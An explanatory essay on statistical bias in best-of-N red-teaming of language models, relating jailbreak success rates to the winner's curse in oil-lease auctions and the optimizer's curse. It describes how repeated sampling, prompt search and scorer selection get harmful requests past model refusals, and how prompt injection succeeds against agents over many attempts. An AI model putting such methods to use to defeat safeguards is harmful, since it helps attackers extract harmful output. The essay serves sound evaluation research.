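# The winner's curse in best-of-N red-teaming

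## What is counted when the best of N attack prompts is reported

Red-teaming is the practice of attacking a system to learn how it fails before malicious attackers do. With language models, it mostly means writing prompts that try to get a model to comply with requests its developer trained it to refuse, such as helping to build a phishing website. A prompt that gets past the refusal is called a jailbreak. Red-teamers used to describe their findings mainly in words. Now they often publish numbers as well, and because a program can write hundreds of attack prompts, those numbers often come from a search in which red-teamers generate N prompts, have a model pick the best one, and report how often the attack succeeded.

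The highest of many noisy measurements tends to be too high by chance. Economists call this the winner's curse, because the winner of an auction is often the bidder who most overestimated the prize. Whether this inflates a red-team result, and by how much, depends on what the red-teamers counted. That can be hard to find out because people use "attack success rate" for several different quantities.

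### The pipeline

A test starts from a harmful request, the attacker's goal. The attacker, a person or a program, turns the request into an attack prompt. The target, the model under attack, responds. A judge then reads the response and returns 1 for a successful attack and 0 for a failed one. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) treats one pass through these steps as one attempt. Most studies use another language model as the judge, but it can also be a human reader, which is expensive, or a crude search for certain phrases.

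Best-of-N testing adds a selection step, in which a model called the scorer ranks the candidate prompts or responses to select the best one. This role is separate from the judge's, which is to decide whether the attack worked, though one model may fill both roles.

The attack success rate (ASR) summarises the judge's verdicts. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) points out that the name suggests a share of attacks, but the published figure is usually a share of requests. If a team makes 100 attempts at each of 50 requests, the denominator of its ASR is normally 50, not 5,000. Teams also choose what counts as success on a request. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (Luo and Han, 2026) lists three conventions in current use: averaging the verdicts over all attempts, counting a request as broken if any of N attempts succeeds (ASR@N), and counting it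 as broken if any of several variants of an attack succeeds. A team can raise its ASR considerably by switching from the average to ASR@N, even with the same prompts.

### Three numbers that share a name

Suppose that every attack prompt has the same small chance p = 0.02 of succeeding against a given request, and that attempts are independent. The red-teamer makes N = 100 attempts. All of them fail with probability (1 − p)^N, so the chance of at least one success is

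ASR@N = 1 − (1 − p)^N = 1 − 0.98^100 ≈ 0.87.

This is the probability of breaking one request, and the share that the red-teamer should expect to break over a large set of such requests. Each prompt still works only 2% of the time, so the expected number of successes among the hundred attempts is two.

If one attempt succeeds, the red-teamer keeps its prompt as the best of the hundred. The prompt's selection score, the score used to choose it, is one success in one trial, or 100%. Its replay rate, how often the same prompt succeeds when it is sent again and the responses are judged correctly, is 2%. A careless writer could call any of the three figures (87%, 100% and 2%) the attack's success rate. The overstatement is the gap between the selection score, or a rate reported from it, and the replay rate. Here it is 98 percentage points.

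If the judge is right, an attacker who can make a hundred attempts and recognise the one that worked will obtain a harmful response about 87% of the time, so that figure is not inflated. Feng and colleagues argue that ASR@N at large N measures practical risk better than a single attempt does, because real attackers can automate their attempts and run them in parallel. The ranking of attacks can also change with N. In their tests on GPT-4.1-mini, random alterations of the prompt's text did worse than a competing method, ADV-LLM, on the first attempt but had overtaken it by the fifteenth.

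ASR@N is misleading when it is read as the strength of one prompt or compared with a figure from a single attempt. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of a study by Huang and colleagues, which reported success on 89% of requests for its own method and 31% for an established attack, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). The new method had 392 responses to choose from for each request, while GCG had only one. A 1% chance of success per attempt becomes 98% over 392 attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent unmodified harmful requests to the small chat model Llama 2 7B, 50 times each at a very random sampling setting. They succeeded on 83% of the requests, more than many elaborate jailbreaks had in another study of that model. The two studies used different judges, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that some of the success credited to clever prompting comes from repetition.

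### Requests differ in difficulty

The formula above assumes that every request has the same p, but real requests vary widely. An average success rate of 2% per attempt could mean that every request has a 2% chance, in which case a hundred attempts would succeed at least once on about 87% of requests. The same average could also arise if 2% of requests succeed every time and the rest never do, and a hundred attempts would then still succeed on only 2%.

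For their baseline, Luo and Han sent 100 plain harmful requests to several targets and counted a request as successful if any attempt within the budget succeeded.

| Attempts per request | Vicuna | GPT-3.5 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 58% | 46% | 5% |
| 15 | 83% | 56% | 5% |
| 36 | 94% | 63% | 6% |
| 80 | 98% | 67% | 9% |

Repeated attempts alone get nearly every request past Vicuna, an old open-weight model, but they barely raise the attack success rate against Claude Sonnet 4. Luo and Han observed a rate of 5% at five attempts and 9% at eighty. If all 100 requests had shared the same chance of success, the rate at eighty would have been about 56%. Evidently, a few requests are easy for the attacker and most are close to hopeless.

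Feng and colleagues model each request as having its own chance of success and assume that these chances follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two shape parameters, α and β. For large N, the share of requests for which every attempt fails shrinks in proportion to N^(−α). A small α means that many requests have a chance of success near zero, so extra attempts help the attacker little. From 100 attempts per request, they predicted ASR@1000 with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the baseline method.

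The success rates for one attempt and for many attempts aren't interchangeable, because the chance of success can be distributed differently across requests while its average stays the same. When Chouldechova and colleagues varied Llama 2's temperature, the setting that controls how random its wording is, the success rate on a single attempt stayed near 20% at all but the highest temperatures. The share of requests with at least one success in 49 attempts still rose with temperature, because more requests had moved from practically no chance of success to a slight one.

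### Where the noise comes from

The winner's curse needs noise to feed on, and a red-team score has three sources of it.

One source of randomness is the target model. Chat models normally draw each word at random from a distribution, so the target can refuse a prompt once and comply with it the next time. Researchers can prevent this by making the target always choose the most likely next word, and Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, found this to be the dominant set-up in the field. It makes a test repeatable but hides the chance of failure under ordinary use, and a prompt that works in this mode may not work reliably when words are drawn at random again.

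Another is the judge. Chouldechova and colleagues give the expected result of a single attempt with an imperfect judge as

measured rate = TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p),

where TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of real successes that the judge counts, and FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. Take a judge that catches 90% of real successes and passes 5% of failures. For a prompt with p = 0.02 the measured rate is 0.018 + 0.049, or about 6.7%, more than three times the truth, and most of the counted successes are mistakes. The weaker the attack, the more the false positives dominate, and as Beyer and colleagues warn, every further attempt is another opportunity for one. Judge errors are also awkward in a way that the target's randomness is not. More trials will average out the luck of the draw, but if a prompt reliably produces responses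 of a sort that the judge misreads, sending it again to the same judge only confirms the error. This is why the replay rate has to rest on correct judgements.

The last source is the small number of test trials. Suppose the red-teamer is more careful than in the earlier example and sends each of the 100 prompts ten times before choosing, and every prompt still has a true success rate of 2%. There is about an 80% chance that at least one prompt will succeed two or more times, in which case the winner will be reported as working at least 20% of the time, though only luck separates it from the other 99. Testing on a small number of requests adds further uncertainty. Beyer and colleagues calculate that 75 successes on 150 requests give a 95% confidence interval from about 42% to 58%, and they cite evaluations with as few as 40 requests. Such sampling error can go in either direction, but selection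 turns it into an upward bias because the red-teamer keeps the high results and discards the low ones.

### Choosing before sending and choosing afterwards

It matters a good deal whether the scorer selects a prompt before or after the target produces the response that the judge will grade. In some methods, selection comes first. GCG, in its usual form, refines a prompt over hundreds of steps and then sends only the final version to the target, once. The graded response is then a fresh draw that played no part in the selection, so the verdicts, over enough requests, give a fair estimate of how well prompts chosen this way perform, apart from judge errors. The selection score, which the red-teamer should not report as the result, may still be much too high.

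Other methods send all N attempts to the target first, and a scorer then picks the response that looks most harmful. Huang and colleagues did this, then had a separate judge grade the scorer's choice. A high score now reflects the luck of that response as well as whatever merit the prompt has. The response is no less harmful for being lucky, and the attacker still got what they wanted, but the luck does not carry over to the next time somebody sends the prompt.

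Beyer and colleagues call the two designs single-trial and many-trial, and want researchers to distinguish between them. Which is the better attack depends on the circumstances. Many weak attempts may be easy to produce, but a provider can notice a stream of near-identical queries. One strong prompt is hard to find but easy to slip past the provider.

### What laboratories currently state

AI companies do not follow one convention in the system cards they publish with their models. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in the company's cyber jailbreak evaluations, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It gives this figure without the number of attempts, so a reader cannot tell from it how often a persistent attacker would succeed.

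Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated September, is more explicit in its test of malicious coding requests. The company ran each of 61 prompts ten times and reports that Mythos 5.1 refused 90.3% of the time. This average over attempts doesn't show how the remaining 9.7% is distributed across prompts, though the per-prompt results Anthropic already has would. If about six prompts get through on every run and the others never do, at least one of ten attempts will avoid refusal on roughly 10% of the prompts. If all 61 prompts have the same 9.7% chance on each run, that figure rises to about 64%.

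An earlier card from the same company does report results by number of attempts, for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides an instruction in material that an AI agent will read during its work, such as an email. According to VentureBeat, the February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 puts the success rate against an agent operating a graphical interface, with extended thinking on and no safeguards, at 17.8% for one attempt and 78.6% by the 200th. With safeguards, the figure at 200 attempts is 57.1%. In a constrained coding environment, the same attack failed all 200 times. If each attempt against the unguarded agent had independently had a 17.8% chance of success, eight attempts would have been enough to reach 79%. It took around 200, which suggests that some of the attacker's openings are easy to exploit and others very hard. The single-attempt figure could not have revealed this.

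## Why the highest bidder overpaid in oil-lease auctions

The winner's curse got its name from the oil business. In the early 1960s, Atlantic Refining won nearly every tract it bid on at a government sale of drilling rights in the Gulf of Mexico. It had bid too much, and its budget was tight for a couple of years afterwards. Managers asked the research department for help. Ed Capen, who later took over the work, told AAPG Explorer, a magazine for petroleum geologists, that the researchers cut the bids for the next sale by about 30%, but that the geologists and geophysicists had also lowered their own figures because they knew the company had been overbidding. Together, the cuts made the bids so low that Atlantic bought nothing.

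Capen and his colleagues Bob Clapp and Bill Campbell published a better answer in 1971, in *Competitive Bidding in High-Risk Situations*. In a passage that the economist Richard Thaler quotes in *The Winner's Curse* (1988), they wrote that since 1950 the Gulf had paid oil companies "something less than the local credit union". They argued that nobody can tell before drilling how much oil lies under a tract, so companies' estimates of the same tract differ widely. The highest serious bid was commonly five to ten times the lowest. A company tends to win the tracts its geologists have overestimated and lose the ones they have underestimated, so its estimates can be right on average across all the tracts it bids on but too high on the ones it wins. *On Competitive Bidding* (1975) later supported this claim with a formal model and extended it well beyond oil.

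Thaler distinguishes two versions of the winner's curse. In the severe version, the winner loses money by paying more than the tract is worth. In the mild version, the tract is worth less than the winner estimated, so the winner is disappointed but may still make a profit. Only the mild version can carry over to a red-team score, because it is about measurement and nobody pays a price in red-teaming.

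### One value and many estimates

Economists model such a sale as a common-value auction, in which the object is worth the same amount, V, to every bidder, but nobody knows V when bidding. Each of the N bidders has a private estimate of V, called a signal. In the simplest version, the signals are unbiased, meaning that they equal V on average, and no bidder has a better source than the others. The signals are also independent given V, so for a tract of a given value, one bidder's error can't be used to predict another's. Signals still tend to rise and fall together across tracts, because a rich tract raises all of them.

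Kagel and Levin (2001), in *Common Value Auctions and the Winner's Curse*, work with a case that needs only simple algebra. Every signal is equally likely to fall anywhere between V − e and V + e. The highest of N such signals lies, on average, a fraction N/(N + 1) of the way up that range, so its average is

V − e + 2e × N/(N + 1) = V + e(N − 1)/(N + 1).

If V = 100, e = 20 and there are ten bidders, the highest signal averages about 116.4. No bidder has made a mistake, and the average of all ten signals is still 100. The extra 16.4 comes entirely from selecting the highest signal.

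A bidder knows their own signal, x, but not V. Suppose that, before anyone studied the tract, all values over a wide range were equally likely. From the signal alone, V could then be anywhere from x − e to x + e with equal probability, and the best estimate is x itself. Learning that x is the highest of the N signals changes the odds. If the value is V, the chance that any one rival's signal falls below x is

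t = (x − V + e)/(2e),

which runs from 0, when V is at the top of its possible range, to 1, when V is at the bottom. All N − 1 rivals fall below x with probability t^(N−1). By Bayes' rule, the probability density of t is now N × t^(N−1), and its average is N/(N + 1). Since V = x + e − 2et, the expected value of the tract is

E[V | x is the highest signal] = x + e − 2e × N/(N + 1) = x − e(N − 1)/(N + 1).

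The bidder with the highest signal in the example should therefore subtract 16.4 from it, which lowers the average winner's signal from 116.4 to 100.

The discount grows with N because beating more rivals is stronger evidence of having been too optimistic. A bidder whose estimate is higher than a single rival's may just have been less pessimistic, but the highest of fifty estimates is much more likely to contain a large error. Capen, Clapp and Campbell wrote that a company that wins a tract against two or three others may feel fine, but that it should feel "ill" after beating fifty.

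### From an estimate to a bid

The discounted figure estimates what the tract is worth to someone with the highest signal. In a first-price auction, where the winner pays their own bid, a bidder who bid this amount and won with the highest signal would only break even on average, so they have to bid lower still to make a profit. Bidding below one's own estimate is called bid shading. In these auctions, it both corrects for what winning reveals and leaves some profit.

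How much profit to aim for depends on what rivals do, so economists look for an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no bidder would gain by changing only their own. For bidders who care only about average profit, Kagel and Levin give the equilibrium bid as x − e plus a small term that quickly approaches zero as signals rise from the bottom of the possible range. With e = 20, each bidder bids about 20 below their signal. When there are ten bidders, 16.4 of this corrects for selection, and the other 3.6, or 2e/(N + 1), is the winner's average profit. Adding bidders increases the correction and reduces the profit by the same amount, so the total stays close to e.

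In a second-price auction the highest bidder wins but pays only the runner-up's bid. The equilibrium bid for the same model is

x − e(N − 2)/N,

which is x − 16 with ten bidders. The derivation differs in one step. Raising a second-price bid slightly makes a difference only if it overtakes the highest rival bid, and the price is then that rival's bid. The bidder should therefore ask what the tract would be worth if the best rival had exactly the same signal. Hendricks, Pinkse and Porter (2003), in *Empirical Implications of Equilibrium Bidding in First-Price, Symmetric, Common Value Auctions*, use the same condition to test bidding in first-price auctions. One rival is now level with x and only N − 2 have to fall below it, so t^(N−2) replaces t^(N−1), the average of t becomes (N − 1)/N, and the discount follows.

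| Bidders | Discount for holding the highest signal | Shading in a second-price auction | Shading in a first-price auction (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.7 | 0 | 20 |
| 4 | 12.0 | 10.0 | 20 |
| 7 | 15.0 | 14.3 | 20 |
| 10 | 16.4 | 16.0 | 20 |
| 50 | 19.2 | 19.2 | 20 |

All figures in the table are for e = 20. A second-price bidder can bid slightly more than the tract's expected value given that its signal is the highest, because the winner pays the second-highest bid. With ten bidders and V = 100, the winner pays 96.7 on average.

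Shading lowers the price the winner pays but doesn't change the signal behind the bid. Even if all ten bidders play the equilibrium perfectly and the winner makes money, the winning signal is still 16.4 too high on average. A red-teamer's selection score is something like that unshaded signal, although in an auction many bidders estimate the value of one object, while in a prompt search one scorer rates many prompts of unequal quality. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, treats both as forms of taking a maximum, but the prompt-search case, known in decision theory as the optimizer's curse, needs its own correction.

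### When bidders share their errors

Independence given V is a strong assumption for oil leases. Hendricks and colleagues report that six companies typically split the cost of a seismic survey, about $12 million, and each then interpreted the data for itself. Interpretations varied a great deal, but a flaw in the survey could have misled all six in the same direction.

Milgrom and Weber (1982), in *A Theory of Auctions and Competitive Bidding*, replaced independence with a weaker condition called affiliation. In their own rough gloss, which *Testing affiliation in private-values models of first-price auctions using grid distributions* quotes, a high estimate from one bidder makes high estimates from the others more likely. The exact condition, for two signals with joint density f, is that

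f(high, high) × f(low, low) ≥ f(high, low) × f(low, high)

for any choice of a high and a low level of each. Signals that agree are at least as likely, in this sense, as signals that disagree. With more variables, V among them, the inequality has to hold for every pair, whatever values the rest take. Independent signals satisfy it with equality, and the uniform model above satisfies it too, so affiliation covers both cases along with many in which bidders share some of their errors.

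Under this condition, Milgrom and Weber ranked auction types by the seller's average revenue. An open auction with rising bids earns at least as much as a second-price auction, which earns at least as much as a first-price auction if bidders are risk-neutral. The worked example fits this ranking, with the seller receiving 96.7 in the second-price auction and 96.4 in the first-price one.

The discount formula assumes independent errors, so it does not carry over to the general case. Suppose each signal is V plus a shared error and a private error, each of up to 10 in either direction. The highest of ten signals then exceeds V by only 8.2 on average, because choosing the highest signal favors a large private error but has no effect on the shared error, which is the same in all ten. A bidder who knew only that signals could be off by 20 and applied the formula would subtract too much on average.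 On any single tract, though, the shared error could still leave every bidder's estimate well above or below V.

### Coin jars and laboratory auctions

Outside the laboratory, it is hard to know what a tract was worth or what a bidder believed. Max Bazerman and William Samuelson avoided this problem in 1983 by auctioning jars to MBA students at Boston University. Some jars held coins, and others held paper clips to which the experimenters had assigned a value. Each jar was worth $8, but the students didn't know that. They ran 48 auctions, four in each of twelve classes, with between 4 and 26 bidders. The students also wrote down their estimates, with a $2 prize for the closest.

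The students' estimates averaged only $5.13, which should have protected them from overpaying, but the winning bids averaged $10.01, for an average loss of $2.01. Thaler and Imas (2025) write in *Economics anomalies are interesting to read about, but do they matter?* that the winner of such an auction almost always overpays, but this experiment supports a weaker claim. According to Kagel and Levin, the winning bid lost money in over half of the auctions, and a few wildly inflated bids strongly affected the average. The students also got no feedback between auctions, so they had no chance to learn.

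In their own experiments with several colleagues, Kagel and Levin gave bidders that opportunity and followed the uniform model closely. For each auction they drew V at random from a known range and gave each student a private signal within a known distance of it. The students started with some cash, gained or lost money on the auctions they won, and dropped out if they went bankrupt. After every auction, the students saw all the bids and signals and the true value.

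| Bidders | Average profit per auction | Average profit in equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Beginners, first nine auctions | −$2.57 | $1.90 |
| Some experience, 3–4 bidders | $4.32 | $7.48 |
| Some experience, 6–7 bidders | −$0.54 | $4.82 |
| Very experienced, 4 bidders | $3.37 | $6.77 |
| Very experienced, 7 bidders | $0.76 | $3.86 |

The size of the possible error varied between experiments, so each profit is comparable only with the equilibrium figure beside it, not with other rows. A few reckless bidders can't explain the beginners' losses, because about 59% of all their bids and 82% of their highest bids exceeded the value that the holder of the highest signal should have expected. About 41% of the beginners went bankrupt.

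The rows for students with some experience come from Kagel and Levin (1986), in *The Winner's Curse and Public Information in Common Value Auctions*. These students had taken part in at least one earlier experiment and made decent money against two or three rivals, but in larger groups they lost money again. Bidders need to shade their bids more in a larger group, but the students bid more aggressively, as if extra rivals only made winning harder. They had apparently learned how much to shade in a small group but not why shading was necessary.

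In some auctions the experimenters announced the lowest signal to all bidders. In equilibrium this should raise the seller's revenue, because bidders have already allowed for the possibility that their own signal is the highest, so most of them find the announcement better news than they had assumed. Revenue did rise in small groups, but in groups of six or seven it fell by $1.79 per auction when it should have risen by $1.78. Kagel and Levin attribute the fall to the winner's curse, arguing that the most optimistic bidders had been overestimating the object's value and that the low signal brought their estimates closer to it.

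Robert Hansen and John Lott objected in 1991 that the students might have been behaving rationally. A bidder who can't lose more than their cash balance has less to fear from a bad purchase, so a high bid may be a worthwhile gamble. Kagel and Levin replied with simulations in which signals could be off by $30. They found that departing from the equilibrium bid was not profitable even with a balance of only $4.50, and 48 of their 50 bidders always had at least that much. Barry Lind and Charles Plott ran auctions in which students earned a steady income from a second experiment and agreed to work off any remaining debt, for example by photocopying. They still found much the same overbidding. Limited liability should also encourage overbidding most when there are few rivals, which is not the pattern observed.

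Thaler describes another experiment, which has no rival bidders. Subjects offer to buy a company that is worth between $0 and $100 a share to its owners, with all values equally likely, and 50% more to the buyer. The owners know the value and accept any offer that covers it. Every positive offer loses money on average, because if the owners accept an offer of B, the company is worth between 0 and B to them, or B/2 on average, and therefore only 3B/4 on average to the buyer. Most people offer between $50 and $75, reasoning that the company is worth $50 on average to its owners and $75 to them. Of 69 MBA students who played twenty times for money and saw the result after each round, only five learned to offer a dollar or less. People seem to neglect what an accepted offer implies about the company's value, just as bidders neglect what winning implies when they treat a winning signal as an ordinary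 one.

### What the leases earned

The largest sale that Capen, Clapp and Campbell examined took place on Alaska's North Slope on 10 September 1969. The Alaska Department of Natural Resources' *Summary of State Competitive Oil and Gas Lease Sales* lists 164 leased tracts and $900,041,605 in winning bids. Thaler reports that the second-highest bids totaled only $370 million. The winner bid at least twice as much as the runner-up on 77% of the tracts and at least four times as much on 26%. According to Pacific Standard's *There's a Name for Why the Winners in an Auction Often Overpay*, the three engineers found that the winners could have bid a third less and still won four out of five leases.

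The Alaska sale shows that the companies disagreed enormously about value, which is the condition under which the curse should be severe. The gaps between the top two bids don't show that anyone paid more than a tract was worth, because rational bidders with different estimates would leave gaps too. In the uniform model, the average gap is 2e/(N + 1).

Walter Mead and two colleagues tracked what 1,223 Gulf leases issued between 1954 and 1969 produced. With future income discounted at 12.5% a year, the average lease lost $192,128. About 62% of the leases were dry, 16% produced too little to be profitable, and 22% made money. Most exploration fails, so the dry leases alone are weak evidence that bidders overpaid, but Thaler argues that the average return was surely lower than the bidders had expected.

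In 1987, Kenneth Hendricks, Robert Porter and Bryan Boudreau analysed the same sales with a 5% real discount rate and different assumptions about prices, and found that the companies had made a profit. They then calculated what each of 18 firms and consortia would have earned if it had multiplied all its bids by a constant while its rivals' bids stayed the same. Twelve would have earned more by bidding less. The median best multiplier was 0.68, and Texaco's was 0.15. A firm could therefore overbid badly while the industry as a whole made money, so the average return is a poor test of the curse.

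Average profits in that study were negative on tracts with seven or more bidders, as one would expect if companies corrected too little for competition. But Kagel and Levin report that Hendricks and his colleagues preferred another explanation. Most tracts attracted fewer than six bids, so a company might have lowered its bid by the right amount for the number of rivals it expected and then faced more.

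Some people also suspected the engineers' motives. If a company persuades its rivals that they are bidding too much, they may all bid less, at the government's expense. Capen himself gave this suspicion some support when he reported that Atlantic's head of research recognised that publishing the method would be "legalized collusion". The motive doesn't make the statistics wrong, but it is a reason to be careful with the industry's complaints about its returns.

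### Bidders who learn to shade

Many economists doubted that large companies would keep making the same expensive mistake, and the laboratory evidence partly supports them. Very experienced students rarely bid above the break-even value and made money on average, even in groups of seven. But they earned only about half of the equilibrium profit with four bidders and a fifth with seven. Some of the improvement may come from selection, since students who had gone bankrupt were probably less eager to return.

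When Douglas Dyer, Kagel and Levin ran auctions with construction managers who bid for contracts as part of their job, the managers did no better or worse than students. The experimenters' explanation was that the managers relied on rules of thumb that worked in their own trade but had no equivalent in the laboratory.

Atlantic's researchers calculated their bids with a computer simulation of 20,000 trials, and later with numerical integration. The bids came to roughly 30% of the estimated value, depending on competition and uncertainty. This was a much deeper cut than in the uniform example because oil estimates were so unreliable. Capen told AAPG Explorer that the company used this strategy for more than thirty years from 1967 and saved about $300 million at one sale. Many managers disliked it because it won them fewer leases, and five to ten years could pass before anyone knew whether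 a lease had been a good purchase.

The best evidence that other oil companies also shaded their bids comes from Hendricks and colleagues, who compared bids made between 1954 and 1970 on unexplored offshore tracts with what the tracts turned out to be worth. Companies bid less than the value they should have expected. They bid less aggressively on tracts with more than six potential bidders, where the data were consistent with equilibrium bidding. The researchers also rejected a model in which companies ignored what winning revealed about a tract's value.

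On tracts with six or fewer potential bidders they did find overbidding, which they attributed to companies overestimating the tracts' value. The discount for winning can't correct this, because it assumes that estimates are right on average before anyone selects the highest. A company also can't count on its estimates staying unbiased once it starts to shade its bids. Kagel and Levin repeat a story from a geologist at a major oil company in Houston. The bidding department had begun bidding so far below the estimates that the company was winning very few auctions, so the geologists, who wanted to drill, raised their estimates.

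## The correction for one scorer choosing among many prompts

In a best-of-N prompt search, a single scorer usually rates N different prompts, each with its own replay rate, and the red-teamer keeps the prompt with the highest score. James Smith and Robert Winkler of Duke University studied this kind of choice in 2006 and named the resulting bias the optimizer's curse. A red-teamer who applies the discount used by bidders in an oil lease auction, where many appraisers estimate a single value, will usually subtract the wrong amount.

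| | Common-value auction | Best-of-N prompt search | Many scorers, one prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | One tract | N prompts | One prompt |
| Estimates | One from each of N bidders | N from one scorer | One from each of N scorers |
| True values | The same for every estimate | Different for each prompt | The same for every estimate |
| The maximum selects | A bidder | A prompt | A score |

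The last column describes a red-team test that would work like an auction. A red-teamer might ask ten models to rate one prompt and report only the highest rating. Sending the same prompt in ten batches and reporting only the highest rating has the same effect, and is easier to do without noticing, for instance by rerunning a test that gave a disappointing result.

### Why the winner disappoints

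Write θ_i for the replay rate of prompt i and X_i for its score. Assume that the scores are on the same scale as the replay rates and are unbiased for every prompt. Let w be the prompt that wins and b the prompt that is really the best. The winner has the highest score, so X_w is at least as large as X_b. The best prompt has the highest replay rate, so θ_w is no larger than θ_b. Together these give

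θ_w − X_w ≤ θ_b − X_b.

The red-teamer doesn't know which prompt is b, but the scores didn't determine which prompt is best, so the right-hand side is zero on average. The left-hand side must then be zero or negative on average, so the winner tends to do worse than its score. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019), which goes through this proof from Smith and Winkler's paper, adds that the left-hand side averages zero only if the best prompt is certain to win. The proof doesn't assume a bell curve, and it allows the errors on different prompts to be related.

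It doesn't give the size of the disappointment, though. In Smith and Winkler's simplest illustration, quoted in the online introduction *Optimizer's curse*, three options are all worth exactly zero. If the estimates have a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate is 0.85 on average.

The expected disappointment shrinks as the options' true values move further apart, but more slowly than Smith and Winkler first thought. *Correction to: “The Optimizer’s Curse”* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) fixes a simulation error that had made the decline look too fast. With true values one standard deviation apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54 instead of the original 0.22. At two standard deviations it is 0.21 instead of 0.05, even though the best option is chosen 92% of the time. A red-teamer can therefore pick the right prompt almost every time and still report too high a number for it.

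### The size of the overstatement

Suppose that replay rates in the pool follow a normal distribution with mean m and variance t², and that the scorer adds independent normal noise with variance s². Here t measures how much replay rates differ between prompts, and s measures how far a score typically is from the prompt's replay rate. Scores then have mean m and variance t² + s².

Let k_N be the expected maximum of N independent standard normal variables. It is about 0.85 for three, 1.54 for ten, 2.51 for a hundred and 3.24 for a thousand. The winning score therefore averages

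m + k_N √(t² + s²).

Only part of the winner's lead over an average prompt is real. Replay rates and scores have covariance t², because the noise is unrelated to the replay rate, so the best linear prediction of a replay rate from a score x is

E[θ | X = x] = m + t²/(t² + s²) × (x − m).

With normal distributions this is also the exact conditional average. Putting the average winning score in place of x gives the winner's average replay rate, m + k_N t²/√(t² + s²). Subtracting that from the average winning score leaves

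overstatement = k_N s²/√(t² + s²).

In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) derive the same expression for systems in which a language model rewrites its own instructions and keeps the highest-scoring version. They note that it is closely related to the breeder's equation. A farmer who breeds only from the tallest plants gets taller offspring, but the offspring keep only the heritable part of their parents' height advantage.

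Suppose a pool has m = 0.20 and t = s = 0.10. A red-teamer would get about that much noise by sending each prompt sixteen times, if about 20% of attempts succeed. With N = 100, the winning score averages about 0.55 and the winner's replay rate about 0.38, an overstatement of 17.7 percentage points before rounding. The search was still worth doing, since the winner works nearly twice as often as an average prompt, but half of its measured lead over the average prompt came from noise.

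The next table keeps m = 0.20 and s = 0.10 and changes the other two quantities.

| N | Spread t | Average winning score | Winner's average replay rate | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.11 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.38 | 0.18 |
| 1,000 | 0.10 | 0.66 | 0.43 | 0.23 |
| 100 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| 100 | 0.20 | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.11 |

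Going from a hundred prompts to a thousand adds only about five points to the overstatement, because k_N grows slowly. The spread of the pool matters more. When all the prompts are equally good, the overstatement reaches its maximum of k_N s, and the search can't find a better prompt. A red-teamer who scores a single prompt N times independently and reports the best score also overstates its replay rate by k_N s on average, which is about 15 points for ten scores with s = 0.10.

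The winning score alone is a poor guide to the winner's replay rate. In the last row, the winning score averages 0.76 and the winning prompt is strong. If the spread and the noise are swapped, so that t = 0.10 and s = 0.20, the winning score still averages 0.76, but the winner's replay rate is only 0.31.

The normal model is an approximation, because rates can't go below 0 or above 1. In the worked example it puts about 8% of scores below zero. In a bounded version of the same example, replay rates follow a Beta distribution with parameters 3 and 12, which has the same mean and standard deviation, and each score is the share of successes in sixteen attempts. The best of a hundred prompts then averages a score of 0.62 and a replay rate of 0.42, so the score overstates the replay rate by about 20 points. The normal model slightly underestimates this gap because the Beta distribution has a longer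 upper tail. It is much less accurate when almost every prompt has a rate near zero or when each prompt gets only one or two attempts, and in those cases it is better to work with the counts directly.

The overstatement is the gap between the winning prompt's score and that prompt's true value. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, distinguish it from the gap between the winning score and the true value of the best option, and from regret, the loss from not picking the best option. In the worked example, the strongest of the hundred prompts has an average replay rate of 0.45. The winning score is about 10 points above that rate and the winner's own rate is about 7 points below it, which together make up the overstatement of nearly 18 points. A developer who used the winner's 0.38 to estimate how dangerous the worst prompt in the pool is would therefore underestimate the danger.

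### Shrinking the winning score

The prediction formula is also the correction. A red-teamer who knows m, t and s should replace a selected prompt's score with

m + t²/(t² + s²) × (score − m).

Statisticians call this correction shrinkage because it pulls each score towards the average of its group, and pulls harder when the scores are noisy. In the worked example the factor is one half, so a winning score of 0.55 becomes 0.375. The replay rate still has a standard deviation of about 0.07 around the corrected figure, which gives a 95% interval from roughly 0.24 to 0.51.

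Shrinkage removes the bias because the corrected figure is the average replay rate of all prompts that would get that score, given the pool. If the red-teamer chooses a prompt by looking only at the scores, the choice adds no information that the corrected figures have not already used. The chosen prompt's replay rate therefore equals its corrected figure on average, whatever rule the red-teamer follows.

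If every score is equally noisy, shrinkage leaves the ranking of the prompts unchanged and only lowers the winner's reported score. With unequal noise, it can also change the winner. Suppose one prompt succeeded in 3 of 4 attempts and another in 24 of 40. With the Beta distribution above, the corrected rate is (3 + successes)/(15 + attempts), which gives 32% for the first prompt and 49% for the second. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* shows that choosing by corrected values produces choices that are as good or better on average.

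Hu and Tang checked the noise model on real prompt rewrites. They had Qwen models write four new versions of an instruction at a time, scored them on a small set of test questions and compared the results with performance on other questions. With 16 questions, the top version's real lead over its group's average was 1% to 51% of its measured lead, depending on the setting. Across nine settings and several test sizes, the normal model predicted this fraction with an average error of 0.064. The instructions were for ordinary tasks such as grade-school mathematics, so the experiment supports the arithmetic of selection but doesn't measure t and s for jailbreaks.

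### When the number of candidates drops out

The shrinkage formula does not depend on N. A prompt that scored 0.55 has a corrected score of 0.375 whether it beat nine others or 999. This seems odd compared with the auction, where a bidder has to subtract more for each additional rival.

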